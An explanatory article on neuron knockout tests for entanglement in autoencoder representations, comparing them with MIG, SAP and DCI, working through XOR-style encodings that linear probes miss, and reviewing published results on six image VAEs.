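# Neuron knockout tests for entanglement, and why linear probes miss XOR-style encodings

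## Units, factors and how the knockout test works

A neuron knockout test checks whether a neural network stores a piece of information in only one place. The tester picks the number inside the network that supposedly holds the information (such as the size of an object in a picture), deletes it, and trains a new predictor to recover the size from the remaining numbers. If that predictor does nearly as well as one trained on all the numbers, the information is also stored elsewhere. Mahon, Sha and Lukasiewicz proposed the test in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2024; preprint 2023) to improve on older measures of how neatly a network separates the properties of its input.

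A researcher might study a network using a large collection of computer-drawn pictures. Each picture shows a square or a circle, in red or blue, at one of several sizes and positions. These properties are factors, meaning known properties of the input that a network may or may not encode. They are known exactly because whoever drew the pictures chose them. The network takes in a picture's thousands of pixel values and puts out ten numbers. Those ten numbers are the network's representation of the picture, and each one is a latent unit, also called a "neuron" or "latent variable". Training determines what each unit responds to, and the researcher has to find this out afterwards because the units have no labels.

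Much of the work on this subject uses autoencoders. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses the picture into the short list of numbers, and a decoder, which redraws the picture from that list. Training adjusts both until the redrawn picture resembles the original, without anyone supplying the names of shapes or colours. Ten numbers cannot store every pixel, so the encoder ends up keeping the facts the decoder needs: what the object is, where it is and what colour it has. But the training goal does not specify how those facts are distributed across the ten units. Colour might occupy unit 3 alone, or colour and shape might both be spread over units 3 to 7, and a decoder could learn to use either arrangement.

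The variational autoencoder (VAE) makes it slightly more likely that factors line up with single units. Its encoder produces a range of likely values for each unit instead of one exact value, and training penalises ranges that stray from a fixed standard distribution. VAEs usually model these ranges as a factorised Gaussian, with a separate bell curve for each unit, which Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2025) describe as encouraging this alignment. Because the alignment isn't guaranteed, researchers want to measure it after training.

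### A strong sense and a weak sense

In the strong sense, a representation is disentangled when each factor has its own unit and no other unit holds any information about that factor. For example, if the square changes from red to blue, one number changes and the other nine stay the same. Mahon and colleagues use this sense. In the weaker sense, each factor may have its own group of units, provided that the groups do not overlap.

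The difference between the strong and weak standards matters for some ordinary factors, such as orientation. Orientation is an angle, and 359 degrees is next to 1 degree, but a single number running from 0 to 360 puts them at opposite ends of its range. A network can avoid this jump by storing the sine and cosine of the angle. That code fails the strong standard because it uses two units for orientation, but it meets the weak one. Researchers have not agreed on one formal definition, so it helps to know which standard the designers of a score intended.

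### Earlier measures

Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, sort existing measures of disentanglement into three families: those that intervene on factors, those that train predictors, and those that compute information. An intervention-based measure holds one factor fixed, varies the others, and checks whether the units' behaviour reveals which factor was fixed. The measures most relevant to the knockout test come from the other two families.

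The best-known information-based measure is the mutual information gap, or MIG, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018. Two quantities go into it. The entropy H(g) of a factor g is the uncertainty about its value, in bits; a factor that is red half the time and blue half the time has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information I(z; g) is the part of that uncertainty that disappears once the value of unit z is known. For each factor, the MIG takes the unit with the most mutual information, call it z_a, and the runner-up, z_b:

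MIG(g) = [I(z_a; g) − I(z_b; g)] / H(g)

If the best unit accounts for 0.9 of the one bit of information about colour and the second-best for 0.1, the gap is 0.8. A wide gap suggests that a single unit encodes most of the information about colour.

The separated attribute predictability (SAP) score, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2017, applies the same subtraction to prediction scores. It is the score of the unit that best predicts the factor on its own, minus the score of the second-best unit. MIG and SAP both evaluate units one at a time, so they miss a factor that depends on a combination of units. In an XOR encoding, for example, the factor is whether two units differ, and neither unit alone carries information about it.

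DCI, from Eastwood and Williams in 2018, is harder to classify. It starts with a predictor that sees all the units at once, commonly a lasso (a linear model that pushes small weights to zero) or a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), and then reads off how much each unit contributed to predicting each factor. The letters stand for three summaries of these importances. Disentanglement, D, is high when each unit matters for only one factor. Completeness, C, is high when each factor relies on only one unit. Informativeness, I, is the predictor's accuracy. To get D for one unit, divide its importances by their sum so that they become shares p_1, p_2 and so on, and compute

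D = 1 − H(p),

with the entropy scaled so that equal shares give H = 1. With two factors, a unit that matters only for shape gets D = 1, a unit with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 gets about 0.53, and a unit that matters equally for both gets 0. C works the same way with the roles of units and factors swapped.

Because the predictor takes all the units as input, DCI is not strictly a per-unit measure. With a random forest as the predictor, it can detect a combination of units, at least in principle, but with a lasso it cannot. Another weakness, which bears directly on knockouts, is that the importances reflect only what one trained predictor relied on. If two units hold the same information, the predictor may rely mostly on one of them, and the score then barely reflects the other.

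Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, in *How Not to Measure Disentanglement*, concluded that existing disentanglement metrics lack two basic properties: giving high scores to representations that are disentangled by definition, and giving low scores to entangled ones. Zhang, Le Blouch and colleagues (2023), in *An extension of disentanglement metrics and its application to voice*, found DCI and MIG too optimistic even on synthetic data with a closed list of factors, because they could recover a factor from an altered version of the representation. This second result resembles what a knockout test is meant to detect.

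### Which unit goes with which factor

Removing "the unit for shape" requires first deciding which unit that is. The older metrics, as Mahon and colleagues describe them, match each factor to the unit that is most informative about it. This allows two factors to be matched to the same unit, which does happen in practice. The preprint's appendix shows an example from a β-VAE (a VAE with a heavier weight on the penalty term) applied to 3D Shapes, a standard set of computer-drawn pictures of coloured objects. The older rule matches two of the factors to unit 5. This is a poor result for a measure of disentanglement, because disentangled factors should not share a unit.

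Their alternative requires every factor to have a different unit. They compute the mutual information between every unit and every factor, then choose the allowed assignment with the largest total. With ten units and five factors, there are 30,240 such assignments. The Kuhn–Munkres algorithm, a standard method for problems like matching workers to jobs, finds the best one without listing them all. In the 3D Shapes case, one of the factors stays with unit 5 and the other moves to unit 1.

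For example, suppose unit A shares 0.9 bits with shape and 0.7 with size, while unit B shares 0.6 with shape and 0.1 with size. A is the best match for both factors, but each factor gets a different unit. The algorithm assigns A to size and B to shape because that totals 1.3 bits, while the opposite assignment totals 1.0.

Shape's matched unit is B, although A is the better source. Matching picks the best assignment for all the factors together, so a factor's matched unit need not be the most informative one for that factor. If the tester knocks out B, a predictor of shape can still use A, and its accuracy will barely fall. The low score correctly indicates that shape has a second source, but it would be wrong to infer that the network encodes shape in a subtle combination of units, since the second source is the single unit A.

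### The test, step by step

With the matching in hand, the procedure for one factor runs as follows.

1. Leave the encoder as it is and run every picture through it, so that each picture becomes a list of numbers with a known value of the factor attached.
2. Train a small neural network, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, to predict the factor from all the units. Record its accuracy on pictures that it did not see in training.
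3. Delete the matched unit from every list.
4. Train a new MLP from scratch on the remaining units, and record its accuracy in the same way.
5. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

In symbols, for the factor whose matched unit is i,

NK_i = Acc(all units) − Acc(all but unit i).

The tester repeats this for each factor and usually reports the average. In their experiments, Mahon and colleagues used an MLP with one hidden layer of 256 units and trained it for 75 passes through the data. The name "knockout" seems to come from gene knockout in biology, where researchers disable one gene and see what the organism can no longer do.

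A high score indicates disentanglement, because removing the unit also removes the information about the factor. A low score means that the remaining units were nearly enough to predict the factor by themselves. The test can detect encodings that MIG and SAP miss because it uses an MLP, which can exploit combinations of units, including nonlinear ones. The accuracies are measured on a separate test set because an MLP could do well on training pictures by memorising them. On unseen pictures, its flexibility helps only if the units contain information about the factor.

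A high knockout score is weaker evidence that the remaining units lack the information than a low score is that they hold it. The accuracy after a knockout is only a lower bound on what those units hold, because an MLP of modest size, trained for a limited time, may fail to find information encoded in an awkward form. Results also vary between training runs, so scores slightly above or below zero should count as zero.

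### Why the full predictor, and why a new one

The test trains a predictor on all the units, as well as one on the units that remain after the removal, so that it can subtract the second accuracy from the first. Without the subtraction, an encoder that outputs only noise would get the highest score for disentanglement, because the remaining units would fail to predict shape. With it, the score is near zero, because both accuracies are at chance. Mahon and colleagues criticize earlier tests of the same kind for relying on the remaining units alone. They also count the matching step as an advantage over those tests, because it means the tester doesn't need to know beforehand which units represent which factors.

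A score near zero can therefore mean either that the factor is available elsewhere or that it was never available. The reader can tell which is true only from the full accuracy, printed next to the score.

The knockout test trains a new MLP without the matched unit because entanglement is a property of the representation, and retraining measures what information the remaining units make available. Researchers often run a different ablation that takes less compute, in which they keep the first MLP, set the unit to zero and see how far accuracy falls. This measures how much that particular MLP relied on the unit, much as DCI's importances do. Suppose that units 1 and 2 are exact copies and both give the shape. The first MLP may depend wholly on unit 1, in which case setting unit 1 to zero would make its predictions collapse and wrongly suggest that only unit 1 encodes shape. A new MLP trained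 without unit 1 learns to use unit 2 and reaches full accuracy.

### The single-unit score and the correction for chance

Mahon and colleagues pair the knockout with a simpler test, single-neuron classification, which measures how accurately a factor can be predicted from its matched unit alone. This single-unit score and the knockout score detect different faults. If colour has a perfect unit of its own and a spare copy elsewhere, the single-unit score is perfect but the knockout score is zero. Mahon and colleagues suggest that the knockout score is more relevant to interpretability, where a researcher wants to know that a factor is encoded in only one unit, and that the single-unit score is more relevant to how well a representation serves later tasks.

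Raw accuracies would mislead when the factors have different numbers of values. Guessing gets a two-valued factor right half the time and a factor with 32 values right about 3% of the time. The preprint therefore rescales an accuracy a, given the accuracy r that guessing would achieve, as

max(0, (a − r) / (1 − r)).

Guessing or worse now scores 0, and perfect prediction scores 1. An accuracy of 80% becomes 0.6 for a factor with two values, 0.7 for three and about 0.79 for 32. The correction also increases the knockout score. As long as both accuracies stay above chance, it divides the raw drop by 1 − r, so a ten-point drop counts as 20 points for a two-valued factor and just over ten for a factor with 32 values.

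The preprint's appendix compares the old and new scores on a made-up case with two units and two balanced factors, shape and colour, each with two values. Unit 1 predicts each factor with 75% accuracy, which is possible if it follows the two factors when they agree and guesses at random when they don't. Unit 2 is noise at first. In the second version of the case, it predicts colour with 70% accuracy but still holds no information about shape. Each figure in the table is an average, taken over the two factors for every score except DCI.

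| Score | Unit 2 is noise | Unit 2 predicts colour at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| MIG | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| SAP | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| DCI (mean of D and C) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Single-unit score | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Knockout score | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The DCI row measures importance by chance-adjusted accuracy. The mean also falls under the two other importance measures in the preprint. MIG and SAP fall because unit 2 becomes informative, which makes it a stronger second-best unit for colour and narrows the gap to the best one. The single-unit score rises because colour, previously matched to a noise unit, is now matched to a unit that carries some information about it.

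Mahon and colleagues regard the change as an improvement, and hence the falling scores as errors. Their reasoning is that colour has gained a unit with nothing else in it, which is a step towards one unit per factor. That seems right as far as it goes, though the fall in the older scores is not pure error. Colour is now readable in two places where before it was readable in one, and somebody who dislikes duplication has a reason to mark the representation down. The knockout score does not move, and it is easy to see why. Shape depends on unit 1 before and after, so its adjusted accuracy drops from 0.5 to 0 when unit 1 goes. Colour has unit 2 as its match, and removing unit 2 costs nothing in either version, because unit 1 is the better source of colour throughout. (The appendix gives the drop for the first of these factors as 0.25, which is the raw figure; with the correction for chance it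 is 0.5, and 0.25 is the average of the two factors.)

The example also shows why the matching must assign each factor a different unit. If both factors could be matched to unit 1, removing it would erase both, and each would be credited with the full drop. The test would then score a shared unit as if it were ideal for each factor.

### Removing several units

Deleting one unit tests for disentanglement in the strong sense. For the weak sense, a tester can rank the units by their mutual information with the factor, delete the top k, retrain, and subtract as before.

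NK(k) = Acc(all units) − Acc(all but the k units most related to the factor)

In the sine-and-cosine code for orientation, the cosine still narrows the angle to two candidates if we delete the sine unit. For example, 30 degrees and 330 degrees have the same cosine. A good predictor will be right about half the time, so the knockout score will be near 0.5, which looks like partial entanglement. If we delete both units and orientation is encoded nowhere else, accuracy falls to chance and the score approaches 1. Together, the two scores describe the code better than either would alone, because they show that orientation is confined to two units.

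The preprint's appendix refers to two knockout results, NK1 and NK2. NK1 is the result of removing the single matched unit. Its rows in the appendix tables give the accuracy after removal, and subtracting them from the rows for the full MLP reproduces the knockout scores in the main text. NK2 has no rows in those tables, and it would be a guess to say that it means removing several units.

If k equals the number of units, no units remain to predict from, so the score equals the full accuracy for every representation, however entangled. Even a moderate k can inflate the score, because the deleted units may also encode several other factors. A high score then shows that the factor was confined to the deleted units, but not that those units encoded only that factor. The ranking also considers each unit separately, so it can miss factors encoded jointly. If two units encode a factor only by whether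 they differ, each has zero mutual information with it, so they rank last and are not deleted. This happens to help the test, because the new MLP can still use the pair to predict the factor.

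## A worked example with three binary units

We can score a three-unit code by hand, and because we choose which units encode the factor, we can tell when a score is wrong. Let g be a factor with two equally common values, such as square (0) and circle (1), and let r be a coin toss unrelated to the picture. XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they agree. Each noise unit is a separate coin toss.

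The table lists the mutual information gap (MIG), the single-unit score and the knockout score for five codes. The last two are corrected for chance. The figures assume unlimited data and a nonlinear predictor that can find any pattern in the data. Because g is the only factor, its matched unit is the one with the most mutual information with g.

| Code | z0 | z1 | z2 | MIG | Single-unit score | Knockout score |
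|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | g | noise | noise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden XOR | g | r | g XOR r | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain copy | g | g | noise | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR only | noise | r | g XOR r | 0 | 0 | 1 if z1 or z2 is the matched unit, 0 if z0 is |
| Bent | 0, 1 or 2, with g = 1 only at 1 | noise | noise | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### How each code gets its scores

In the clean code, z0 carries the whole bit of information about g and the other units carry none. Removing z0 lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, or from 1 to 0 after correcting for chance.

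The hidden XOR code keeps that perfect unit and adds a second source of g, split across z1 and z2. Since r is a coin toss, g XOR r is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever g is, so neither z2 nor z1 helps predict g on its own. Together they give g exactly, because they differ when g is 1 and agree when g is 0. The one-time pad, an unbreakable cipher, works the same way, with r as the key and z2 as the encrypted message. Mahon and colleagues use this encoding as their main example of what older metrics miss, and MIG gives it the same perfect score as the clean code. Of the three scores in the table, only the knockout score differs between the two codes.

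Checking every pair of units would catch this case, but not one where the encoding is spread over three units. With two coin tosses r and s, a network could store r, s and g XOR r XOR s in three units, and no pair would contain any information about g. An MLP trained on all the remaining units could still, in principle, recover g.

The plain copy has an ordinary spare unit, so the two best units tie and MIG falls to 0, as its designers intended. In *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) subtract the second-best unit's score partly because they see no need for a second informative unit once one models the factor reliably. The knockout score is also 0, as it is for the hidden XOR.

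The XOR-only code drops the perfect unit and encodes g only as the XOR of z1 and z2. All three units have zero mutual information with g, so they tie for matched unit. On a finite sample, noise breaks the tie, and the match is z1 or z2 about two times in three. Removing either one lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, because the other is useless alone, and the knockout score is a perfect 1. This is a false pass, since no single unit encodes g. The information exists only when both units are read together, a property called synergy. *A Measure of Synergy based on Union Information* (2024) calls XOR "the hallmark" of synergy.

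The single-unit score reveals the false pass, because the matched unit predicts g no better than guessing. A knockout score of 1 is therefore a good result only if the single-unit score is also high. The knockout score for this code is also unstable. If z0 is the matched unit, removing it loses no information about g and the score is 0, so repeating the measurement on a new sample could change the score from 1 to 0 even with the same encoder.

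In the bent code, z0 has three values instead of two. It is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and g is 1 only when z0 is 1. For example, z0 could track an object's size, with g recording whether the object is medium-sized. Since z0 determines g completely, the code's perfect scores are correct, but a measuring procedure will produce them only if it can separate the middle value from the other two. MIG usually can. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) computes it by sorting each unit's values into 20 bins, which would keep 0, 1 and 2 apart. The single-unit score may not, because the formula that Mahon and colleagues give for it uses only as many bins as the factor has values, which is two here. If those bins are intervals, the middle value has to share one with 0 or 2. Accuracy is then 75%, which gives a score of 0.5 instead of 1.

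### Why a linear predictor fails on XOR

A predictor that has only z1 and z2 from either XOR code faces four equally likely points. At (0, 0) and (1, 1) the factor is 0, and at (0, 1) and (1, 0) it is 1. A linear rule predicts 1 when w1·z1 + w2·z2 + b is positive. To be right at all four points, it would need

- b ≤ 0, from (0, 0)
- w1 + b > 0, from (1, 0)
- w2 + b > 0, from (0, 1)
- w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0, from (1, 1).

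Adding the conditions from (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. Adding the other two gives w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0. These inequalities contradict each other, so no line separates the points. Seilkhan and Taizhanov (2026), in *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem*, give a similar proof and credit the observation to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose 1969 book *Perceptrons* analysed the limits of single-layer networks. The result also follows from geometry, because the segment joining the two points where g is 0 crosses the segment joining the other two at (0.5, 0.5), which could not happen if a line separated the two pairs. According to *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of a university course, a line can separate the classes for 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two bits, all except XOR and its opposite.

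A linear rule can still do better than chance. The rule "predict 1 when z1 + z2 is above 0.5" is wrong only at (1, 1), so it is right 75% of the time. No linear rule can beat that, because every linear rule misclassifies at least one of the four points. After correcting for chance, 75% accuracy becomes a score of 0.5.

Logistic regression, a common choice of linear probe, does not find this rule. It converts the weighted sum into a probability and is trained to minimise the log loss, which is high for confident mistakes. With w1 = w2 = 1 and b = −0.5, the rule above has an average loss of 0.78 (in natural logarithms). Assigning a probability of 0.5 to every input gives a lower loss, 0.69, so training produces that solution instead.

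No choice of weights beats guessing on that measure. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from representations, proves that a linear predictor can beat a constant answer on a convex loss only if the classes have different average positions. (A loss is convex if its graph never bends downwards, as with the log loss.) Here both classes average to (0.5, 0.5), so the weighted sum has the same average in both. With a convex loss, spreading the sums around that average never lowers the expected loss, and for the log loss on these four points it always raises it. The best weights are therefore zero, which gives 50% accuracy.

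The theorem covers convex losses but not raw accuracy, so a linear rule can be 75% accurate even though logistic regression doesn't find it. He, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* about how well a score ranks positive examples above negative ones. When the class averages are equal, some linear scores can still be useful for ranking, but an optimally fitted logistic probe gives every input the same score.

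In a real sample, the four points rarely appear equally often, so the fitted weights are small but not zero, and the resulting rule may be right at one, two or three of the points. Its accuracy on new data could be 25%, 50% or 75%, with an average of 50% over many samples. A single linear probe that reaches 75% on a balanced two-valued factor is therefore compatible with a pure XOR, and the tester should repeat the fit on other samples before drawing a conclusion.

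### What makes XOR readable

One extra input is enough to fix the linear probe. For bits,

g = z1 + z2 − 2·z1·z2,

which gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 at the points (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). If the tester supplies the product z1·z2 as a third input, g becomes a weighted sum of the inputs. *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem* (2019) shows the contrast with ordinary linear regression, whose best fit is the constant 0.5 without an added nonlinear input and exact with one.

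Testers rarely know which product to add. A probe that includes every product and square has 66 coefficients for ten units, but about half a million for a thousand. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, therefore use a smaller probe that multiplies a few weighted sums of the units. In Pythia, a family of open language models, adding one such product to a linear probe improved how well it ranked positive examples above negative ones by 17 to 20 percentage points on a task about agreement between words. Lee and Kondor prefer this kind of probe to a very flexible one, which may succeed by learning the task itself.

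An MLP can compute XOR with two hidden units, and *The XOR Problem* gives suitable weights. One hidden unit switches on when z1 + z2 is at least 0.5, which means at least one bit is 1. The other switches on when z1 + z2 is at most 1.5, which means the bits are not both 1. The output is 1 when both hidden units are on, which happens only at (0, 1) and (1, 0). Seilkhan and Taizhanov trained logistic regression and an MLP with one hidden layer on four noisy clusters around the XOR points. With 100 examples per cluster and modest noise, the MLP reached perfect accuracy on test data, while logistic regression failed.

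Units in real autoencoders are rarely binary. Mahon and colleagues suggest |z1 − z2|, with both units between 0 and 1, as a continuous version of XOR. It equals XOR when both units are 0 or 1, but a single unit now carries some information about the factor. For instance, if z1 is 0.5, the difference cannot exceed 0.5. When the units are independent and uniformly distributed, each has about 0.22 bits of mutual information with the difference, and a nonlinear predictor given one unit can explain a tenth of the difference's variance. A linear predictor explains none of it, even with both units. MIG and the single-unit score could therefore detect such an encoding weakly, though far less well than a nonlinear predictor that combines the units.

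### Running both predictors

The next table gives the chance-adjusted accuracy of logistic regression and of an MLP on each code, before and after removing the matched unit. For the XOR-only code, the matched unit is z1 or z2.

| Code | All units, logistic | All units, MLP | Remaining units, logistic | Remaining units, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden XOR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
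| Plain copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A knockout test that used logistic regression would score the hidden XOR code 1 − 0 = 1 and pass it as clean. The remaining units contain all the information about g, but not in a form that a weighted sum can use. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the general point that a linear probe's failure does not show that the information is absent.

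Using only an MLP causes a different problem. The hidden XOR and the plain copy both get a knockout score of 0, although the copy involves an ordinary duplicate and the XOR involves a combination that no single-unit test would find. Also running logistic regression on the remaining units distinguishes them, because it succeeds on the copy and fails on the XOR. Both results are needed to explain a low knockout score rather than just report it.

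The MLP column assumes an ideal predictor, but a real one needs enough training data. *Diffeomorphic Learning* (2018) tested classifiers on a harder XOR-like task with 50 inputs, in which two randomly placed inputs were nonzero and the class depended on whether they were equal. With 100 training examples per class, an MLP with one hidden layer was wrong 34.5% of the time, though it did well with 250 per class. If an MLP had the same error rate on the remaining units of the hidden XOR code, the knockout score would be about 0.7 instead of 0, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the code was mostly disentangled.

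An MLP can do worse than a linear probe on the same input. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), a study of models that connect images and text, compared the two on spatial relations, using only a record of which words appeared as input. The linear probe, a logistic regression, scored 0.359 on the study's own measure, and the MLP scored 0.218. It therefore makes sense to use the higher of the two accuracies as the estimate of what can be decoded from the units.

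The XOR-only and bent codes have identical rows, even though the first encodes g across two units and the second in one. The rows match because the sum z1 + z2 in the XOR-only code behaves like the bent unit: it takes the values 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and g is 1 only at the middle value. The two-unit hidden layer described above uses only that sum, so it would also solve the bent code unchanged. *Multithreshold Entropy Linear Classifier* (2014) uses the same fact to separate XOR-like clusters with one weighted sum and two cut-off points, where ordinary linear classifiers got at most 50%.

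When an MLP beats a linear probe, the extra accuracy may come from a combination of units or from one unit with a bent response. The single-unit score distinguishes the two codes because it is 0 for the XOR-only code and 1 for the bent code (or 0.5 with two bins).

The same ambiguity can arise after a knockout. Suppose that z0 equals g and z1 encodes g nonlinearly. After z0 is knocked out, logistic regression fails on the remaining units and the MLP succeeds, as with the hidden XOR, but here z1 alone encodes g. To rule this out, the tester can train a nonlinear predictor on each remaining unit separately. If all of these predictors fail while the MLP on all the remaining units succeeds, the factor must be encoded in a combination of units.

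## Knockout results in six image autoencoders

Mahon and colleagues ran the knockout and single-unit tests on six autoencoders, using three standard image datasets. dSprites has 737,280 black-and-white pictures of a single object, which varies in horizontal position, vertical position, size, orientation and shape. 3dshapes has 480,000 coloured scenes of an object in a room. Its factors are the colours of the floor, wall and object, the object's size and shape, and the camera angle. MPI3D shows an object on the end of a robot arm. Its factors include the object's colour, size and shape, the arm's position and the camera's height.

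The autoencoders differ in how they encourage disentanglement:

- β-VAE puts a heavier weight on the VAE's penalty term.
- β-TCVAE penalises total correlation, which measures how far the units as a group are from being independent.
- FactorVAE penalises the same quantity, but estimates it with a second neural network.
- PartedVAE penalises the distance between the distribution of its units and a multivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions). It counts twice among the six, because Mahon and colleagues trained it both without labels and in a semi-supervised version with some labels.
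- WeakDE uses a small number of labelled examples to estimate how the units should be distributed for each factor, then trains the encoder to match.

### The averages

The table gives averages, in percentage points, over each dataset's factors and over five runs. The knockout scores are differences in accuracy, without the correction for chance.

| Model | Single-unit score, 3dshapes | Linear, all units, 3dshapes | MLP, all units, 3dshapes | Knockout, 3dshapes | Knockout, dSprites | Knockout, MPI3D |
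|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 19.9 | 79.0 | 99.8 | 8.0 | 39.9 | 19.8 |
| β-TCVAE | 20.1 | 76.3 | 99.9 | 8.1 | 31.3 | 17.8 |
| FactorVAE | 16.9 | 65.2 | 98.1 | 16.8 | 32.9 | 23.2 |
| PartedVAE | 43.8 | 70.8 | 96.2 | 60.2 | 34.9 | 9.5 |
| PartedVAE, semi-supervised | 68.3 | 65.4 | 88.9 | 41.8 | 14.5 | 3.3 |
| WeakDE | 15.4 | 73.3 | 99.8 | 2.5 | 5.9 | 6.0 |

In the β-VAE trained on 3dshapes, an MLP given all the units is almost always right, but the matched units score only 19.9 by themselves. Removing the matched unit lowers the MLP's score by only 8.0 points. Mahon and colleagues infer "a distributed, non-linear entangled encoding across all neurons" from gaps like these.

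The drop in accuracy varies widely between factors, which the averages don't show. The β-VAE's accuracy on camera angle falls by an average of 34 points over the five runs, about 70% of the total drop. Its accuracy on wall colour, object colour and shape falls by less than two points each.

The word "non-linear" also fits some factors better than others. In the first run, a linear classifier that uses all the units identifies each of the three colours with 99% accuracy, compared with 20% to 23% for the matched unit alone. Colour is therefore spread over several units, but a weighted sum can recover it. The linear average is only 79.0 because the same classifier gets 56% on size and 36% on shape.

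PartedVAE, trained without labels, has by far the highest knockout score on 3dshapes. In its first run, the matched unit alone predicts camera angle with 99.5% accuracy. Without that unit, the MLP's accuracy falls from 99.1% to 8.0%, close to the 6.7% expected from guessing. Although this network disentangles camera angle, it entangles wall colour, which it spreads more widely across its units. The matched unit alone predicts wall colour with 37.5% accuracy, and removing it lowers the MLP's accuracy only from 98.9% to 94.2%.

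Some knockout scores are low partly because the factors were hard to decode even with the full MLP. Semi-supervised PartedVAE scores 3.3 on MPI3D, but its full MLP is only 60.6% accurate. WeakDE on 3dshapes is a clearer case of entanglement, since it scores 2.5 even though its full MLP is 99.8% accurate.

### One β-VAE, factor by factor

The next table covers the first β-VAE run on dSprites. All the figures are uncorrected accuracies, in percent.

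| Factor | Guessing | Matched unit alone | Linear, all units | MLP, all units | MLP, remaining units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 3.1 | 40.8 | 70.1 | 89.6 | 17.6 |
| Vertical position | 3.1 | 46.8 | 72.1 | 92.9 | 20.8 |
| Size | 16.7 | 44.8 | 48.0 | 99.0 | 48.8 |
| Orientation | 2.5 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 65.5 | 50.0 |
| Shape | 33.3 | 52.2 | 44.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 |

Horizontal position comes closest to the disentangled ideal. Removing the matched unit lowers accuracy by 72 points, to 17.6%. That is still well above guessing, so the remaining units carry some information about position. The matched unit alone gets 40.8%, less than half the accuracy of the full MLP. Part of that gap may come from the single-unit test, which divides the unit's range into 32 bins, one for each position, and counts a near miss as an error.

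The results for size vary across the five runs. In three, the matched unit alone gets about 45%, and the remaining units get 48% or 49%. In the other two, the matched unit gets 31% to 33%, and the remaining units get 75% to 80%. The same training recipe can therefore concentrate size in one unit or spread it out.

Removing the unit matched to shape lowers the accuracy of predicting shape only from 99.6% to 98.9%, and the remaining units reach at least 98.9% in every run. But a linear classifier given all the units gets 44.3%, not far above the 33.3% from guessing among three shapes. WeakDE has the same pattern on dSprites. With β-TCVAE, the remaining units also predict shape almost as well as the full set, but a linear classifier gets 65% to 85%, so a weighted sum of the units can recover much of the information about shape.

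### Is the shape encoding an XOR?

Mahon and colleagues say their results show that nonlinear encodings such as XOR "occur in practice". The shape result is their best evidence, and it does establish that the remaining units hold nearly everything needed to identify the shape.

A simple linear copy of shape in the remaining units is also unlikely. If a weighted sum of those units could recover shape, the linear classifier with all the units could have used the same sum by giving the matched unit a weight of zero. It reached only 44.3%, so the remaining units probably encode shape nonlinearly.

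The encoding still may not be an XOR or any other combination of units. One remaining unit could encode shape through a bent response that an MLP can read but a linear classifier can't, as in the bent three-unit code. Mahon and colleagues argue that an MLP's greater power can improve accuracy on unseen pictures only if the units contain a distributed encoding. The bent unit is a counterexample, because it gives the MLP an advantage without a distributed encoding.

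The matched unit may have a bent response. Used alone, it predicts shape with 52.2% accuracy, eight points better than the linear classifier that uses all the units, including this one. The single-unit test can assign any shape to any of its three bins, but a fitted linear classifier may never predict the shape assigned to the middle bin. At least some of the linear classifier's failure therefore seems to come from the response of this one unit.

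Because of how units are matched to factors, a knockout may also miss the most informative unit for a factor. In the appendix's example of a β-VAE on dSprites, unit 7 is the most informative unit for both factor 3 and factor 4. The matching assigns unit 7 to factor 3 and unit 3 to factor 4. If the factors are numbered in the order of the result tables, counting from zero as they are for 3dshapes, factor 3 is orientation and factor 4 is shape. Knocking out "the unit for shape" would then remove unit 3 and leave the most informative unit for shape, unit 7, in place. The appendix shows the same pattern for β-TCVAE and PartedVAE on dSprites.

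The rule for choosing the match makes this more likely because it adds up mutual information in bits without dividing by each factor's entropy. Orientation has 40 values and can contribute up to 5.3 bits, while shape has three values and can contribute at most 1.6 bits. The rule can therefore match a unit to orientation even if that unit determines shape completely.

Nobody has reported how well unit 7 alone predicts shape, and the example may come from a different run than the table. The preprint also lacks the two checks that would settle most of the question: a linear classifier trained on the remaining units, and a separate nonlinear predictor trained on each one. Its results therefore support a second, nonlinear source of shape information, but they don't show that this source is a combination of units.

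### Surviving a knockout as fault tolerance

A low knockout score isn't necessarily a defect. Mahon and colleagues point out that a representation is fault tolerant if it still supports good predictions after losing a unit. Researchers in the 1980s cited fault tolerance as one of the main advantages of distributed representations, and the brain also tolerates a good deal of damage. A perfectly disentangled representation is more fragile, because losing one unit removes all the information about one factor. Mahon and colleagues conclude that disentanglement may not always be desirable, and that researchers who pursue it should say what benefit they expect.

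The conflict is real, but a knockout test demonstrates only a weak kind of fault tolerance, because the tester trains a new MLP after removing the unit. A low knockout score shows that retraining can compensate for the missing unit. If a unit failed inside a working system, the rest of the system would have to keep using its existing weights. Only an ablation that keeps the old predictor would test that.

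### Errors in the published tables

Several of the preprint's figures contradict each other. WeakDE's full accuracy on dSprites is 99.8% in the main results and 79.0% in the results for unseen combinations. The factor-by-factor accuracies average 80%, so 99.8% is almost certainly a mistake. The factor-by-factor knockout drops average 8.6 points, not the published 5.9, but WeakDE has the lowest score on dSprites with either figure.

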